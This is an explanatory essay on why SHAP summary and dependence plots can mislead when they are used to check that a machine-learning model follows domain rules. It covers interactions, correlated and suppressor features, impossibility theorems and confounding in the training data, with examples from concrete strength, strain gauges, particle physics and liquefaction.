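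A small group's dots may also be hidden under the majority's, so *Explainable Machine Learning in Healthcare* (2026) cautions against using the summary plot when an important subgroup contains very few patients. In the 90/10 example, however, a reader who found and enlarged the small group's dots would still see red on the right and blue on the left.

Counting the signs doesn't solve the problem either. *From Abstract to Actionable* (2025) explains predicted house prices by comparing pairs of houses. For each of three features, it reports how often the attribution has the expected sign (positive for floor area and building grade, negative for traffic noise) and treats a high rate as evidence that the model behaves as expected. In the 90/10 example, ordinary interventional SHAP would give a rate of 100 per cent. Comparing random pairs would be a slightly better test, with a rate of 99 per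 cent, because the sign is wrong only when both cases belong to the reversed group. Pairs chosen for their similarity would show the wrong sign more often, because both cases would more often come from the same group.

### Mixed colours can mean a strong effect

Suppose the prediction is x₁ times x₂, where x₂ is equally often +1 and −1 and x₁ is spread evenly around zero. Increasing x₁ by one unit raises the prediction by one unit where x₂ = +1 and lowers it by one unit where x₂ = −1. The average slope over the background is zero, so the SHAP slope for x₁ is half the model's slope, or +0.5 where x₂ = +1 and −0.5 where x₂ = −1.

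The row for x₁ has red and blue dots at both ends and purple ones in the middle. Mixed colours are usually taken to mean that a feature has no simple direction, which is true here, but they don't mean that the feature hardly matters. A feature with a weak effect also produces mixed colours, but its row is narrow. The row for x₁ is as wide as that of a feature that adds a steady 0.5 per unit to every prediction, and the two features rank equally by mean absolute SHAP value.

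Other summaries miss the effect altogether. A partial dependence plot for x₁ is flat, and the colour score that Ismaili and colleagues calculated for their weather model would be zero here. A SHAP dependence plot shows the effect as two straight lines that cross, and colouring the dots by x₂ separates them. For the 90/10 model, the same plot would show two rising lines, one steep and one shallow, which would reveal the interaction but not that the rule is reversed.

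Curved effects can also mix the colours. *φ-Table* (Kim, Choi and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a prediction that depends on the square of a feature. High and low values both have positive SHAP values, and values near the middle have negative ones. The feature can be the most important in the model even though the straight line that best fits its effect is flat.

Kim and colleagues propose a table that reports importance and direction separately. They rank the features by mean absolute SHAP value, select the top few and fit a linear regression to the model's predictions (not to the real outcomes) using only those features. Each feature gets a coefficient with a confidence interval. If the interval includes zero, the feature has no clear direction. The table also gives the share of the variation in predictions that the regression explains, which they call fidelity, and a measure of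 how much the coefficients change when they resample the cases.

The first test used artificial data with a known formula. The data included two features with straight-line effects, one with a symmetric curve, an interacting pair, two that largely duplicated other features, and pure noise. Over 100 repetitions, 55.6 per cent of the top-ranked features had no clear direction, mostly because the data were designed to include many such features. The regression got the sign of both straight-line features right every time.

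On seven real datasets, using random forests, directionless features were less common:

| Dataset | Top-ranked features without a clear direction | Fidelity of the linear summary |
|---|---:|---:|
| Airfoil noise | 0% | 0.64 |
| Power plant output | 0% | 0.98 |
| Concrete strength | 2% | 0.61 |
| California housing | 12% | 0.80 |
| Energy efficiency of buildings | 12% | 0.93 |
| Air quality | 19% | 0.96 |
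| Bike sharing | 36% | 0.40 |

These results are reassuring about average trends, at least for concrete, but they are much weaker evidence about directional rules. In the 90/10 example, the regression coefficient for x₁ would be clearly positive (0.85 before standardising), and the table would list the feature as having a clear direction. For concrete, the fidelity is 0.61, so the straight-line summary misses about two fifths of the variation in the model's predictions. Some of that variation is curvature that breaks no rule, such as the flattening of strength with age, and some may be interaction.

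### What SHAP interaction values recover

Any prediction can be written as a constant, plus a part for each feature alone, plus a part for each pair, each triple and so on. *InstaSHAP* (Enouen and Liu, 2025) uses a long-known form of the Shapley value to show how SHAP divides these parts among the features. A feature's SHAP value is its own part plus an equal share of every joint part it belongs to, such as half of a pair's effect or a third of a triple's. The SHAP value alone doesn't show how much of it came from each part.

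SHAP interaction values, which Lundberg, Erion and Lee introduced for tree models in 2018, keep the pairs separate. For features i and j, the basic quantity is

v(S with i and j) − v(S with i) − v(S with j) + v(S)

The interaction between two features is the change in the model's expected output from learning both values, minus the changes from learning each one alone. SHAP averages this difference over the sets S that contain neither feature and assigns half of the result to each feature. A feature's main effect is its SHAP value minus its halves of its interactions with all other features.

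In the 90/10 example, the main effect of x₁ is 0.85 per unit in both groups. In the smaller group, the interaction value is −0.675 for each feature, or −1.35 together. The main effect plus the whole interaction is 0.85 − 1.35 = −0.5, the slope that the ordinary SHAP values did not show. In the product example, the main effect is zero and the interaction is the entire prediction, so a reader can tell that x₁ has a strong effect whose direction depends on x₂.

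The separation is exact only if no interaction involves more than two features. Suppose a model's prediction is the product of three features that are each equally often +1 and −1. Knowing one or two of the features doesn't change the average prediction, so the model consists entirely of a three-way interaction. When the prediction is +1, each ordinary SHAP value is 1/3 and each interaction value is 1/4, although no pair interacts without the third feature. Each feature also gets a "main effect" of −1/6 to make the totals agree, although the model has no main effects. Enouen and Liu prove a general version of this limit for a related family of measures called Faith-SHAP. They show that a measure covering groups of up to k features is enough to answer every question about a class of models only if none of those models has an interaction among more than k features. Ordinary SHAP is the case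 k = 1, so it is sufficient only for models without interactions.

Enouen and Liu use this to propose a practical check, which is to train an additive model (a sum of one curve per feature) on the same data. If it matches the black box in accuracy or can reproduce its predictions, SHAP explanations are generally trustworthy for that dataset. If it does neither, the black box is probably using interactions that SHAP obscures. The check would work on the 90/10 example, where the best additive model accounts for only 78 per cent of the variation in predictions. If the reversed group were 1 per cent of cases, it would account for 98 per cent, and most people would call that a match. The check is therefore better at preventing misreadings of the average trend than at finding rare violations.

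### Bilodeau's theorem on local behaviour

A positive SHAP value for a single case does not reliably show that a higher feature value would raise the prediction, though some users read it that way. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) shows that this inference can be no better than guessing.

Even when a model has only one feature, the SHAP value is f(x) minus the average prediction, so a positive value means only that the model predicts more than average at x. The prediction could be rising, falling or flat there. Changing the model far from x can move the average up or down, and so produce any SHAP value at x, without affecting the model's behaviour near x.

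Their theorem generalises this to many features. It covers every attribution method that is complete, meaning that the attributions add up to the prediction minus the average, and linear, meaning that in a model without interactions each feature's attribution depends only on its own part. SHAP is both. Suppose a user wants to decide whether the model behaves in one way near a case (for example, rising in feature j) or in another (falling), using only the attributions for that case. Let specificity be the guaranteed chance of being right when the first is true, and sensitivity the guaranteed chance when the second is true. For any decision procedure,

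specificity + sensitivity ≤ 1

A coin toss gives exactly 1, so no procedure has a better guarantee than guessing.

The theorem assumes that feature j can vary continuously around the case and that some of the background data lies outside the neighbourhood, which is nearly always true of numerical data. It also assumes that the class of possible models is rich enough to combine the chosen behaviour near the case with simple piecewise-linear behaviour elsewhere. Moderately large neural networks meet this second condition, but linear models don't. Boosted trees don't strictly meet it because their predictions change in steps, but their predictions far from the case can vary just as freely.

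A guarantee has to cover the worst model in the class, but Bilodeau and colleagues give two reasons to doubt that SHAP is more reliable on trained models. First, in a family of one-feature curves of the form axⁿ − x, with a drawn at random, the sign of the attribution disagrees with the sign of the true slope at x = 1 at least a quarter of the time, given a mild condition on the background data. Second, they trained ten neural networks on each of eight standard datasets, five of tables and three of images. They found the true local direction by varying one feature at a time by up to 10 per cent of its range and rerunning the model. SHAP was close to random guessing in almost all the experiments. Simpler methods that use only the model's behaviour near the case, such as its gradient, sometimes did much better on the tables. Running the model repeatedly near the case, as they did to get the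 true answers, avoids the problem.

The theorem limits what one case's attributions can reveal, but a summary or dependence plot shows many cases, so the result is less damaging to the colour pattern than it sounds. With a single feature, the SHAP values across all cases trace the model's curve exactly, apart from a constant shift, and a dependence plot correctly shows where the curve rises and falls. The same is true of each feature in any additive model. The plot becomes unreliable when features interact, as in the 90/10 example. The theorem does rule out the common shortcut of treating the sign of one bar in a single prediction's explanation as advice about what to change.

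### Deciding features with a score of zero

A Shapley value of zero can also mislead. Bilodeau and colleagues cite an analysis of cancer trials that took Shapley values near zero as a sign that an eligibility criterion had no effect on survival. But Huang and Marques-Silva (2023), in *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability*, found that for some simple yes-or-no functions, a relevant feature has a Shapley value of zero while an irrelevant one does not. They call a feature relevant to a prediction if it belongs to at least one minimal set of features whose values guarantee that prediction, whatever the values of the other features.

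Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva (2026), in *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution*, give a very small example, with two features that are each equally often 0 and 1:

| x₁ | x₂ | Prediction |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 0 | 0 | −0.5 |
| 0 | 1 | 1.5 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |

When x₁ = 1, the model predicts 1 whatever the value of x₂. The average prediction is 0.75 when neither feature is known, 1 when only x₁ = 1 is known, and 1.25 when only x₂ = 1 is known. If both features equal 1, the SHAP value of x₁ is therefore ½(1 − 0.75) + ½(1 − 1.25) = 0, and that of x₂ is ½(1.25 − 0.75) + ½(1 − 1) = 0.25. SHAP attributes the whole difference from the average prediction to x₂, even though changing x₂ alone would not change this prediction.

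The slope formula gives zero because changing x₁ from 0 to 1 lowers the prediction by 0.5 in this case but raises it by 0.5 on average over the background, and the two effects cancel. If a domain rule says that the prediction should rise with x₁, the plot does not show that the model breaks it in this case.

In *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023), Huang and Marques-Silva prove that such functions exist for any number of features above two or three. *SHAP scores fail pervasively even when Lipschitz succeeds* (2024) extends the examples to models whose output can't jump when the input changes slightly. These proofs show that the failures exist, but not how often trained models have them.

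Some users argue that SHAP has proved its worth. Létoffé and colleagues quote a defence that mentions discoveries published in leading journals and more than 34,000 citations, and they answer that popularity can't establish rigour. They are right about the citations, but successful discoveries would be some evidence of SHAP's worth if people had confirmed them by other means.

Another reply is that the counterexamples concern relevance, which SHAP does not measure. A feature's value is relevant if it helps to guarantee the prediction. SHAP measures how far learning that value moves the average prediction, and the correct figure for x₁ in the example is zero. Enouen and Liu do not reject the criticism, but they trace both it and Bilodeau's theorem to the way SHAP merges interactions into one number per feature. On that account, a SHAP value of zero is unambiguous only in an additive model.

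In *Towards trustable SHAP scores* (2024), the critics attribute the problem to the value function, not to Shapley's formula, and propose a replacement that sets v(S) to 1 if the known features guarantee the prediction and to 0 otherwise. In the example, x₁ then scores 1 and x₂ scores 0. Létoffé and colleagues compared the resulting rankings with SHAP's. On a scale from 0 to 1, average agreement ranged from 0.84 for a small dataset of iris flowers to almost 0 for images of handwritten digits. The new scores don't help check a directional rule, because learning another value can never undo a guarantee. The scores are therefore never negative, and a plot of them would have no points to the left of zero.

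Some researchers suggest that domain experts should check SHAP's output against what they know. Létoffé and colleagues consider this check error-prone for complex models.

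## Correlated inputs: which feature gets the credit, and with which sign

The second premise is that the SHAP values in a feature's row reflect that feature's own contribution. The derivations so far assumed independent features, which are rare in engineering data. Concrete with more superplasticizer usually contains less water, and the water-cement ratio is one column divided by another. When features are correlated, SHAP can assign credit to a feature that the model never uses. Correlation can also make a correct model look wrong, because a feature's effect with the others held fixed may have the opposite sign from its overall relation to the outcome.

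### Credit for an unused feature

For a linear model, the interventional SHAP value of a feature is

φᵢ = βᵢ × (xᵢ − μᵢ)

where βᵢ is the feature's coefficient and μᵢ is its average. Revealing feature i replaces its average with its actual value, and this changes the prediction by the same amount in every order. Chen and colleagues point out that the formula is the same whether or not the features are correlated. In an interventional summary plot of a linear model, a row therefore has red on the right exactly when the coefficient is positive.

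Conditional SHAP values depend on the correlations as well. Take a model that predicts x₁ and ignores a second feature, x₂. Both features follow a standard normal distribution, with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and their correlation is 0.8. Someone who knows only x₂ should expect x₁ to be 0.8x₂, so the two value functions differ in one row:

| Known features | Interventional average prediction | Conditional average prediction |
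|---|---:|---:|
| None | 0 | 0 |
| x₁ | x₁ | x₁ |
| x₂ | 0 | 0.8x₂ |
| Both | x₁ | x₁ |

The conditional SHAP value of x₂ is ½(0.8x₂ − 0) + ½(x₁ − x₁) = 0.4x₂, and x₁ gets the remaining x₁ − 0.4x₂. The interventional values are 0 for x₂ and x₁ for x₁. Although changing x₂ never changes a prediction, its row in the conditional summary plot runs perfectly from blue on the left to red on the right, and its bar in the bar chart is more than half as long as the bar for x₁.

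Chen and colleagues produced the same effect with health-survey data on 25,535 Americans. They trained a linear model to predict death within five years from age, income, blood pressure and waist circumference, leaving out body mass index. Interventional SHAP gave body mass index no credit. Conditional SHAP gave it some, because it is correlated with features in the model, and gave the other features less credit than interventional SHAP did.

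Conditional SHAP can also hide a violation of a domain rule. Suppose the model is x₁ − 0.2x₂, with the same correlation, and the domain rule is that raising x₂ should raise the outcome. The model breaks this rule in every case. But the conditional SHAP value of x₂ is 0.2x₂ + 0.08x₁, so its row has mostly red dots on the right and appears to confirm the rule. Interventional SHAP gives −0.2x₂, which shows the violation.

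The original TreeSHAP, which needs no background data, is a partial exception. Kumar and colleagues note that it can't credit a feature that appears in none of the trees, because the trees contain no information about that feature's distribution.

### The dispute over the value function

Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, make a causal argument for interventional SHAP. They distinguish an object's true features from the numbers entered into the program. The true features may influence each other or share a common cause in unknown ways. But only the entered numbers cause the output, and changing one leaves the others as they were. To find the effect of an entry, one should therefore draw the unknown entries from their usual distribution, without adjusting them to the known ones. The interventional value function does this, and it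 requires no knowledge of causes in the outside world.

Janzing and colleagues use the example of a model that returns x₁ when x₁ and x₂ are always equal and are each 0 or 1. Conditional SHAP gives the unused x₂ a value of plus or minus a quarter, the same as it gives x₁. They think the interventional calculation, which Lundberg and Lee used only as an approximation, is the right quantity, and they warn other researchers against trying to improve SHAP by estimating the conditional quantity more accurately.

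Aas, Jullum and Løland (2019) try to make that improvement in *Explaining individual predictions when features are dependent*. They argue that assuming independence can give very wrong explanations even for a linear model, and they extend Kernel SHAP to handle dependent features. This disagreement is partly about definitions. Aas and colleagues measure error against the conditional values, which they take to be the true ones, while Janzing and colleagues reject that target.

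Chen and colleagues report a more substantial objection from Christopher Frye and colleagues. Interventional SHAP runs the model on combinations of values that could not occur, and the model's output for them may be meaningless. Conditional SHAP can also reveal substitutions that interventional SHAP misses. If a bank removes a sensitive feature from a model but leaves in others that closely track it, conditional SHAP can still give the removed feature credit.

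Chen and colleagues think the choice depends on whether the question is about the model or the data, and they give an example of each. In the first, they trained a logistic regression to predict loan defaults. For each applicant, they set features to their averages one at a time, in descending order of SHAP value. The predicted log-odds of default fell much faster when they used the interventional ranking. This is almost true by definition, because in a model with linear log-odds, a feature's interventional SHAP value is the amount the log-odds change when that feature is set to its average.

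In their other example, from biology, they took measurements of 1,000 genes in leukaemia patients and simulated a drug response that depended on 40 of those genes. They then fitted a Lasso model, a linear regression that tends to keep only a few features from each correlated group. Conditional SHAP ranked more of the 40 genes near the top, because it spread credit to genes that the model had dropped in favour of correlated ones. This supports using conditional SHAP to choose genes for further study, but the example tested only the ranking of genes, not the direction of their effects.

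Kumar and colleagues object to both definitions. They object to conditional SHAP because its result depends on which redundant features the analyst includes. In the example with a correlation of 0.8, suppose the data also contain an exact copy of x₂. The two copies then get about 0.27x₂ each, or 0.53x₂ in total, compared with 0.4x₂ for x₂ before the copy was added. The credit for x₁ falls by the difference, although the model's predictions are unchanged.

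They object that interventional SHAP is sensitive to the model's behaviour on inputs unlike any in the training data. They cite an experiment by Slack and colleagues, who built models that discriminated on a protected feature for realistic inputs but behaved differently on the unrealistic combinations that Kernel SHAP generates, so the explanations made the models look fair.

Janzing's side has the stronger argument when the goal is to check a directional rule, because a conditional plot can show a clear direction for an input that has no effect. The objection about impossible inputs still applies, and how much it matters depends on how many of the combinations are impossible and how the model behaves on them. An author who reports a matching plot should at least state which definition it uses, because a match in a conditional plot may only mean that the feature is correlated with others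 that the model uses.

### A correct model with a reversed row

Even with interventional SHAP and a perfect model, a row can have the "wrong" colours. Suppose an engineer wants to infer the load on a beam from two strain gauges. The gauge on the beam responds equally to load, s, and to temperature, n. A second gauge nearby responds fully to temperature but only slightly to load. Load and temperature are independent, have equal variance and are measured as departures from their averages:

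outcome = s

x₁ = s + n

x₂ = n + 0.2s

Subtracting the second reading from the first cancels the temperature and leaves 0.8s. The exact predictor is therefore

s = 1.25 × (x₁ − x₂)

The interventional SHAP values are 1.25x₁ and −1.25x₂, so the row for the second gauge has red dots on the left and blue dots on the right. But the second gauge's reading is positively correlated with the load, at about 0.20. An engineer who knows that both gauges read higher under heavier loads would expect red on the right in both rows, and might reject the model even though it makes no errors.

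The model is right because it compares cases with the same x₁. If the first gauge reads 3 and the second reads 1, the load is 2.5. If the first still reads 3 but the second reads 2, more of the first reading came from temperature, and the load is only 1.25.

Dropping the second gauge would produce a model that passes the visual check but explains only half of the variation in load. The best prediction from the first gauge alone is ½x₁, so its SHAP plot has red on the right, as expected. Conditional SHAP doesn't solve the problem either, because it gives the second gauge a value of 0.375x₁ − 0.529x₂, which produces a row of mixed colours that still leans slightly the wrong way.

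Statisticians call a feature like the second gauge a suppressor, because its main use is to cancel noise in another feature. According to *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (2021), such features can considerably reduce a model's error without being statistically related to the outcome. *Explainable AI needs formalization* (Haufe, Wilming and colleagues, 2024) gives a medical example. Suppose the risk of a disease depends on blood pressure but not on age, and normal blood pressure rises with age. A good model would use age to judge whether a patient's blood pressure is unusually high, so age would get credit even though it is unrelated to the disease.

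Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables*, worked out the SHAP values for a general case with two features. One feature contains the signal plus noise. The other contains only noise, with a correlation of c between the two noises. Apart from a scaling factor, the best linear classifier gives the suppressor an interventional SHAP value of

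φ₂ = −c × (s₁ / s₂) × x₂

where s₁ and s₂ are the standard deviations of the noise in the two features. The suppressor gets no credit only if the noises are uncorrelated. Its direction depends entirely on the sign of c and has nothing to do with the outcome. The conditional value is also non-zero when c is, and it depends on the value of the other feature too.

Haufe and colleagues conclude that experts can't use SHAP and similar methods "in a straightforward way to validate or invalidate" a model. Their standard is that a feature should get credit only if it has a statistical association with the outcome, and SHAP fails it. But for an engineer asking how the model behaves, −1.25 is the correct answer for the second gauge. Comparing it with "Higher readings go with heavier loads" is a mistake, because that rule describes what happens when everything varies together, while the row shows the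 effect of changing only one input. A domain rule is comparable with the row only if it holds the same other features fixed.

In *cc-Shapley* (2026), Martin and Haufe show how easily people could misread such a row. In their simulated example, a doctor uses blood glucose to test for diabetes, but the patient has eaten breakfast. Carbohydrates and diabetes both raise glucose, and breakfast has no effect on whether the patient has diabetes. Yet the Shapley values associate more carbohydrates with a lower probability of diabetes, because a large breakfast could also explain a high reading. By their formula, a patient with a glucose reading of 121 has a roughly 50 per cent chance of diabetes after a carbohydrate intake of 30, but less than 1 per cent after an intake of 60.

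The predictions are sound, but a reader could take the row to mean that a big breakfast protects against diabetes. Another simulation used body mass index, blood glucose and average blood sugar as features. Body mass index on its own raised the probability of diabetes, but its Shapley values showed the opposite effect once the two blood measurements were taken into account.

It is easy to see that breakfast's apparent protective effect is not medically real, but the same pattern is harder to recognise with less familiar features. A row reversed by a suppressor can look identical to one reversed by a modelling error. Martin and Haufe argue that telling them apart requires knowledge of what causes what, which neither the data nor the model contains.

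### Jet width in a quark-gluon classifier

*The Physics Behind ML-based Quark-Gluon Taggers* (Vent, Winterhalder and Plehn, 2026) contains a reversed row. When protons collide at high energy, they produce quarks and gluons, which turn into narrow sprays of particles called jets. Gluons radiate more, so their jets usually contain more particles and are wider. Vent and colleagues simulated both kinds of jet and trained a small neural network to tell them apart, with a high score meaning "quark".

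The network had four inputs: the number of particles, the width of the jet, a measure of how unevenly the particles share the momentum, and an energy correlation that combines the particles' momenta with the distances between them. The network's AUC was 0.863, so it would score a random quark jet higher than a random gluon jet 86.3 per cent of the time.

The SHAP plot showed the expected directions for the number of particles and the energy correlation, with low values pushing the score towards "quark". The direction for width was reversed, with narrow jets getting negative SHAP values, as if narrowness were a sign of a gluon. Vent and colleagues attribute this to SHAP rather than the network, because width and the number of particles are correlated and SHAP varies one independently of the other.

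Their account also contains a simpler explanation. They write that the network correctly learned that a narrow jet with many particles is characteristic of gluons. If a narrower jet is more likely to be a gluon jet when the number of particles is fixed, the reversed row describes the network accurately, and width acts much like the second strain gauge. But they also write that, given the number of particles, narrowness should favour a quark. The two statements can't both be true of jets with many particles. Rerunning the network with only the width changed would show which statement describes its behaviour.

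To remove the problem, they replaced width with a ratio of two measures of how the energy spreads out from the centre of the jet. This ratio is almost uncorrelated with the number of particles. The AUC rose slightly to 0.872, and in the new plot the ratio, the number of particles and the energy correlation were all straightforward to interpret. However, the new plot describes a new network, so it can't show that the old network responded correctly to width.

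The energy correlation then changed direction when they trained a network on a larger set of correlated inputs. They stress that this came from a change in how SHAP divided the shared information, not in the physical meaning. Coefficients in ordinary regression can change sign for a similar reason. Adding an input changes what is held fixed when the others vary, so the same feature's row measures something different.

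They finally chose three nearly uncorrelated inputs, whose SHAP ranking agreed with a separate analysis of a larger network. This choice had two drawbacks. The AUC was 0.865, compared with 0.878 for a set of four inputs that included the energy correlation. And hardly any textbook would have a rule about the direction of one input's effect, because that input is a fragmentation measure multiplied by a ratio of energy correlations, with multiples of the particle number and an adjusted width added or subtracted.

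If researchers treat every unexpected row as an artefact of correlation and change the inputs until the plot agrees with theory, the agreement is no longer evidence that the model has learned the domain rules. They could avoid this by choosing uncorrelated inputs before seeing any SHAP values.

### Concrete mixes that nobody could make

Concrete shows how hard it can be to change one input while holding the others fixed. Yeh's data give the ingredients in kilograms per cubic metre of concrete, and together they must fill that cubic metre. Adding 20 kilograms of water takes up 20 litres, so about 53 kilograms of gravel or sand must come out. Apart from small differences in trapped air, no two real mixes differ only in water content.

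Adding water to a finished batch doesn't avoid this problem, because it dilutes the other ingredients. If a one-cubic-metre batch contains 300 kilograms of cement and the added water expands it to 1.02 cubic metres, the cement content falls to 294 kilograms per cubic metre. The sand and gravel contents also fall by 2 per cent. "More water, all else equal" makes sense as a change to the model's inputs, but it describes a mix that can't exist and so isn't in the data. For a small amount of water the discrepancy is slight, and the model's answer is probably still informative. Interventional SHAP, however, makes large changes. It may combine the water content of a very wet mix with the cement, sand and gravel contents of a dry one.

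Calculated features such as Hossain's water-cement ratio make this worse. A mix with 180 kilograms of water and 360 of cement has a ratio of 0.5, but interventional SHAP may keep the two amounts and take a ratio of 0.7 from another mix. The model's prediction for this impossible combination then enters the SHAP values.

When several rows share the effect of water, one row can show the expected colours even though the model violates the rule. For example, a linear model of strength in MPa might include −40 times the water-cement ratio and +0.2 times the water content in kilograms. The row for the ratio has red dots on the left, as Abrams' law requires. If we ignore the small change in volume, adding 20 kilograms of water to a mix with 150 kilograms of water and 300 of cement raises the ratio from 0.50 to 0.567. This lowers the prediction by 2.7 MPa, but the water term raises it by 4 MPa. The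 model therefore predicts that the wetter mix is 1.3 MPa stronger, and it makes the same kind of error for every mix with more than 200 kilograms of cement.

With +0.05 instead of +0.2, the model would correctly predict that adding water weakens any realistic mix, but the row for water would still have red on the right. Neither row alone shows what the model predicts when someone adds water.

Superplasticizer makes concrete stronger in large part because it lets the mix use less water, so some of the credit it got in the studies by Zhen and colleagues and by Chakma and colleagues may belong to the reduction in water.

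For example, suppose water and superplasticizer are standardised and have a correlation of −0.6, and a model predicts strength as minus the water content. Conditional SHAP gives superplasticizer 0.3 times its own value, so its row has red on the right although the model doesn't use it. Interventional SHAP gives it zero. But a trained model might use superplasticizer as a stand-in for low water, and interventional SHAP would then correctly show that the model uses it. Someone who took this to mean that superplasticizer itself strengthens concrete might add it without reducing the water, and get a runnier mix with little of the expected gain in strength.

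### What the remedies can repair

Grouping is the simplest remedy for divided credit. Aas and colleagues propose adding up the SHAP values of features that depend on each other. In the example where the model ignores x₂, the group's total is x₁ under either definition, and for the strain gauges it is exactly the load. The whole group can also be revealed at once, as if it were a single feature, which addresses the objection about redundant copies. If x₂ and its copy count as one feature, their combined share returns from 0.53x₂ to 0.4x₂, whereas adding up their separate values would leave it at 0.53x₂.

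A group's dots can't be colored red for high values and blue for low ones, though, because water, cement and their ratio have no single combined value. Grouping can show that the mixture proportions matter a great deal, but not that the model has learned the right direction for water's effect.

Removing redundant features keeps a SHAP plot readable. Khan, Bakht and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable AI for Solar PV Power Forecasting*, tried this with a model that predicts the next day's output of a solar plant in Porto. The forecast of average sunlight for each hour had a correlation of 0.96 with two other inputs and 0.81 with a third. They removed those three other inputs and one more related input. The typical error rose only from 11.79 to 11.85 per cent of the plant's capacity, but the sun's height in the sky, which had ranked low, became the second most important feature.

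The SHAP ranking had stayed nearly the same when they retrained the full model on different periods, so a stable ranking does not rule out this problem. They recommend removing or grouping redundant inputs to see whether the conclusions hold, which is an easy and useful test. If a feature's direction changes when a near-duplicate is removed, the original direction was not good evidence for a rule. But even a direction that stays the same could still be due to a suppressor or to a correlated feature that remains in the model.

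Better background data can reduce the number of impossible cases. *RelShap* (Lee, Fonseca and Stoyanovich, 2026) looks for columns that other columns fully determine and fills in unknown values only in ways consistent with those relationships. In its loan example, age determines a "life stage" of young, middle or older. Kernel SHAP evaluated the model on a 35-year-old in the "older" stage and reported life stage as the main reason for the prediction. When such combinations were ruled out, life stage got no credit and age ranked first.

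By default, the method searches for columns that can be calculated from one or two others, so it should recognise that water and cement determine the water-cement ratio. The requirement that all the ingredients fill a cubic metre involves many more columns, so the search would miss it. Conditional SHAP is meant to respect every kind of dependence, but Lee and colleagues point out that any error in estimating the distributions carries over directly into the SHAP values. Conditional SHAP also brings back the problem of giving credit to features that the model does not use.

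Causal variants of SHAP use information about which features influence which. Frye and colleagues' asymmetric version, as Kumar and colleagues describe it, can restrict the average to orders in which causes come before their effects. The result then depends heavily on the assumed causal order. In the concrete model that uses only water, suppose engineers choose the dose of superplasticizer first and then reduce the water. Superplasticizer's attribution is then 0.6 times its value. If they instead choose the water first and then add enough superplasticizer to make the mix flow, its attribution is zero. Ordinary conditional SHAP averages the two and gives 0.3 times its value. The model is the same in all three cases, and both causal orders are plausible.

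Martin and Haufe propose a method called cc-Shapley to deal with suppressors. It uses what the outcome would be if someone had set the other features to their values, whereas ordinary Shapley values only take those values as observed. cc-Shapley gives breakfast no credit for a lower risk of diabetes and restores the expected direction for body mass index. In their analysis, an earlier causal version of SHAP still gave breakfast a misleading negative effect.

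The method needs a correct causal diagram and two fitted models for each pairing of a feature with a set of other features, which is more than a thousand models for eight features. These are new models of the outcome, not the black box that the engineer wants to check. A match with a domain rule would therefore support a claim about diabetes or concrete, but it would not show whether the original model had learned the rule.

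Accumulated local effects (ALE), which He and colleagues used alongside SHAP, stay with the original model and avoid most impossible inputs. For each short interval of a feature's range, the method moves only the cases already inside it from the lower edge to the upper edge:

local effect = average over cases in the interval of [ f(upper edge, other features) − f(lower edge, other features) ]

ALE adds up the local effects from left to right to produce its curve. For a mix with 182 kilograms of water, it might change the water content only from 180 to 185, so the mix stays close to a real recipe. A partial dependence plot would try the same mix with every water content in the data. For this reason, Khan and colleagues recommend ALE over partial dependence when inputs are correlated. Wilming and colleagues found that, in their linear example, interventional SHAP values have the same form as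 the partial dependence curves. Hossain's two kinds of plot may therefore share the same weakness, in which case the second adds less support than it seems to.

On the examples above, ALE gives a flat line for a feature that the model ignores and a slope of −1.25 for the second strain gauge. Both results describe the model's response correctly, so a suppressor's curve can still contradict an expectation based on raw correlations. But each interval uses different mixes, so the curve as a whole doesn't show what would happen to one mix as its water content rose from 150 to 250 kilograms. Like a partial dependence plot, the curve is an average and can hide exceptions. If the water-cement ratio is a separate input, the standard calculation changes the water but not the ratio, so the analyst has to recalculate the ratio at every step to find out what the model predicts when someone adds water.

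## Attributions that repeat the training data

The third premise is that a matching pattern reflects the domain rule and not the particular cases in the sample. Even if interactions and correlated inputs cause no trouble, and a row of the plot shows exactly how the model responds to a feature, the model still learned that response from recorded cases. The row will look wrong if the sample happens to contradict a true rule, and it will look right if the sample agrees with the rule for some incidental reason.

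### How the sample gets into a SHAP value

SHAP calculates its values from the model and the feature values. The recorded outcomes affect the result only through training, which fits the model's predictions to them. With enough data, a flexible model's predictions approach the average outcome among sampled cases with the same feature values, or the share of "yes" cases if the outcome is yes or no. Its SHAP values then describe that average, whatever produced it.

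A missing variable can reverse the direction. Suppose the outcome depends on a feature x and on something that nobody measured, u:

outcome = a × x + b × u

Suppose also that u tends to vary with x in the sample, so that its average at a given x is c × x. The best prediction from x alone is then (a + bc) × x, and the SHAP value is

φ = (a + bc) × (x − average x)

The domain rule is about a feature's own effect, a, but the slope in the plot is a + bc. Suppose each unit of shaking adds 2 points of risk (a = 2), each unit of soil firmness removes 3 (b = −3), and strongly shaken sites happen to have firmer soil, by one unit per unit of shaking (c = 1). The slope is then 2 − 3 = −1, so the row contradicts a rule that is true at every site. A feature that has no effect (a = 0) but is high where the soil is soft (c = −1) has a slope of +3, so its row could confirm a false rule.

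More cases of the same kind don't help, because a + bc stays the same. A held-out test set from the same sample doesn't help either, since the model's predictions are accurate there for the same reason.

Problems in the training data other than missing variables also affect what the model learns. Where the sample has a gap, the model bases its predictions on neighbouring cases. How the outcome was measured determines what the model learns to predict, and wrong labels shift predictions for similar cases towards the wrong values.

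### Strong shaking and low risk in Christchurch

The Christchurch model has several of these problems. Its SHAP plot agrees with domain knowledge about the river and the groundwater, but strong shaking lowers the predicted risk.

Hsiao and colleagues examine two sites that the model classified correctly. One had fairly weak shaking (0.376 g) and spread, and shaking contributed +1.29 to its log-odds. The other had strong shaking (0.532 g) and did not spread. Shaking contributed −2.05 at that site, and the model gave a 22.8 per cent probability of spreading. Without that contribution, the base value and the other four contributions add up to about +0.83, or a probability of 70 per cent. The model therefore classified the second site correctly only because shaking had the "wrong" effect, with strong shaking lowering the predicted probability of spreading.

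This happens because 83 per cent of the training sites with shaking above 0.52 g had not spread, compared with 58 per cent of all training sites. A model that repeated the observed rate for those sites would give them log-odds of ln(0.17/0.83) = −1.59, which is 1.22 below the base value of −0.37. Repeating that rate could therefore account for more than half of the −2.05.

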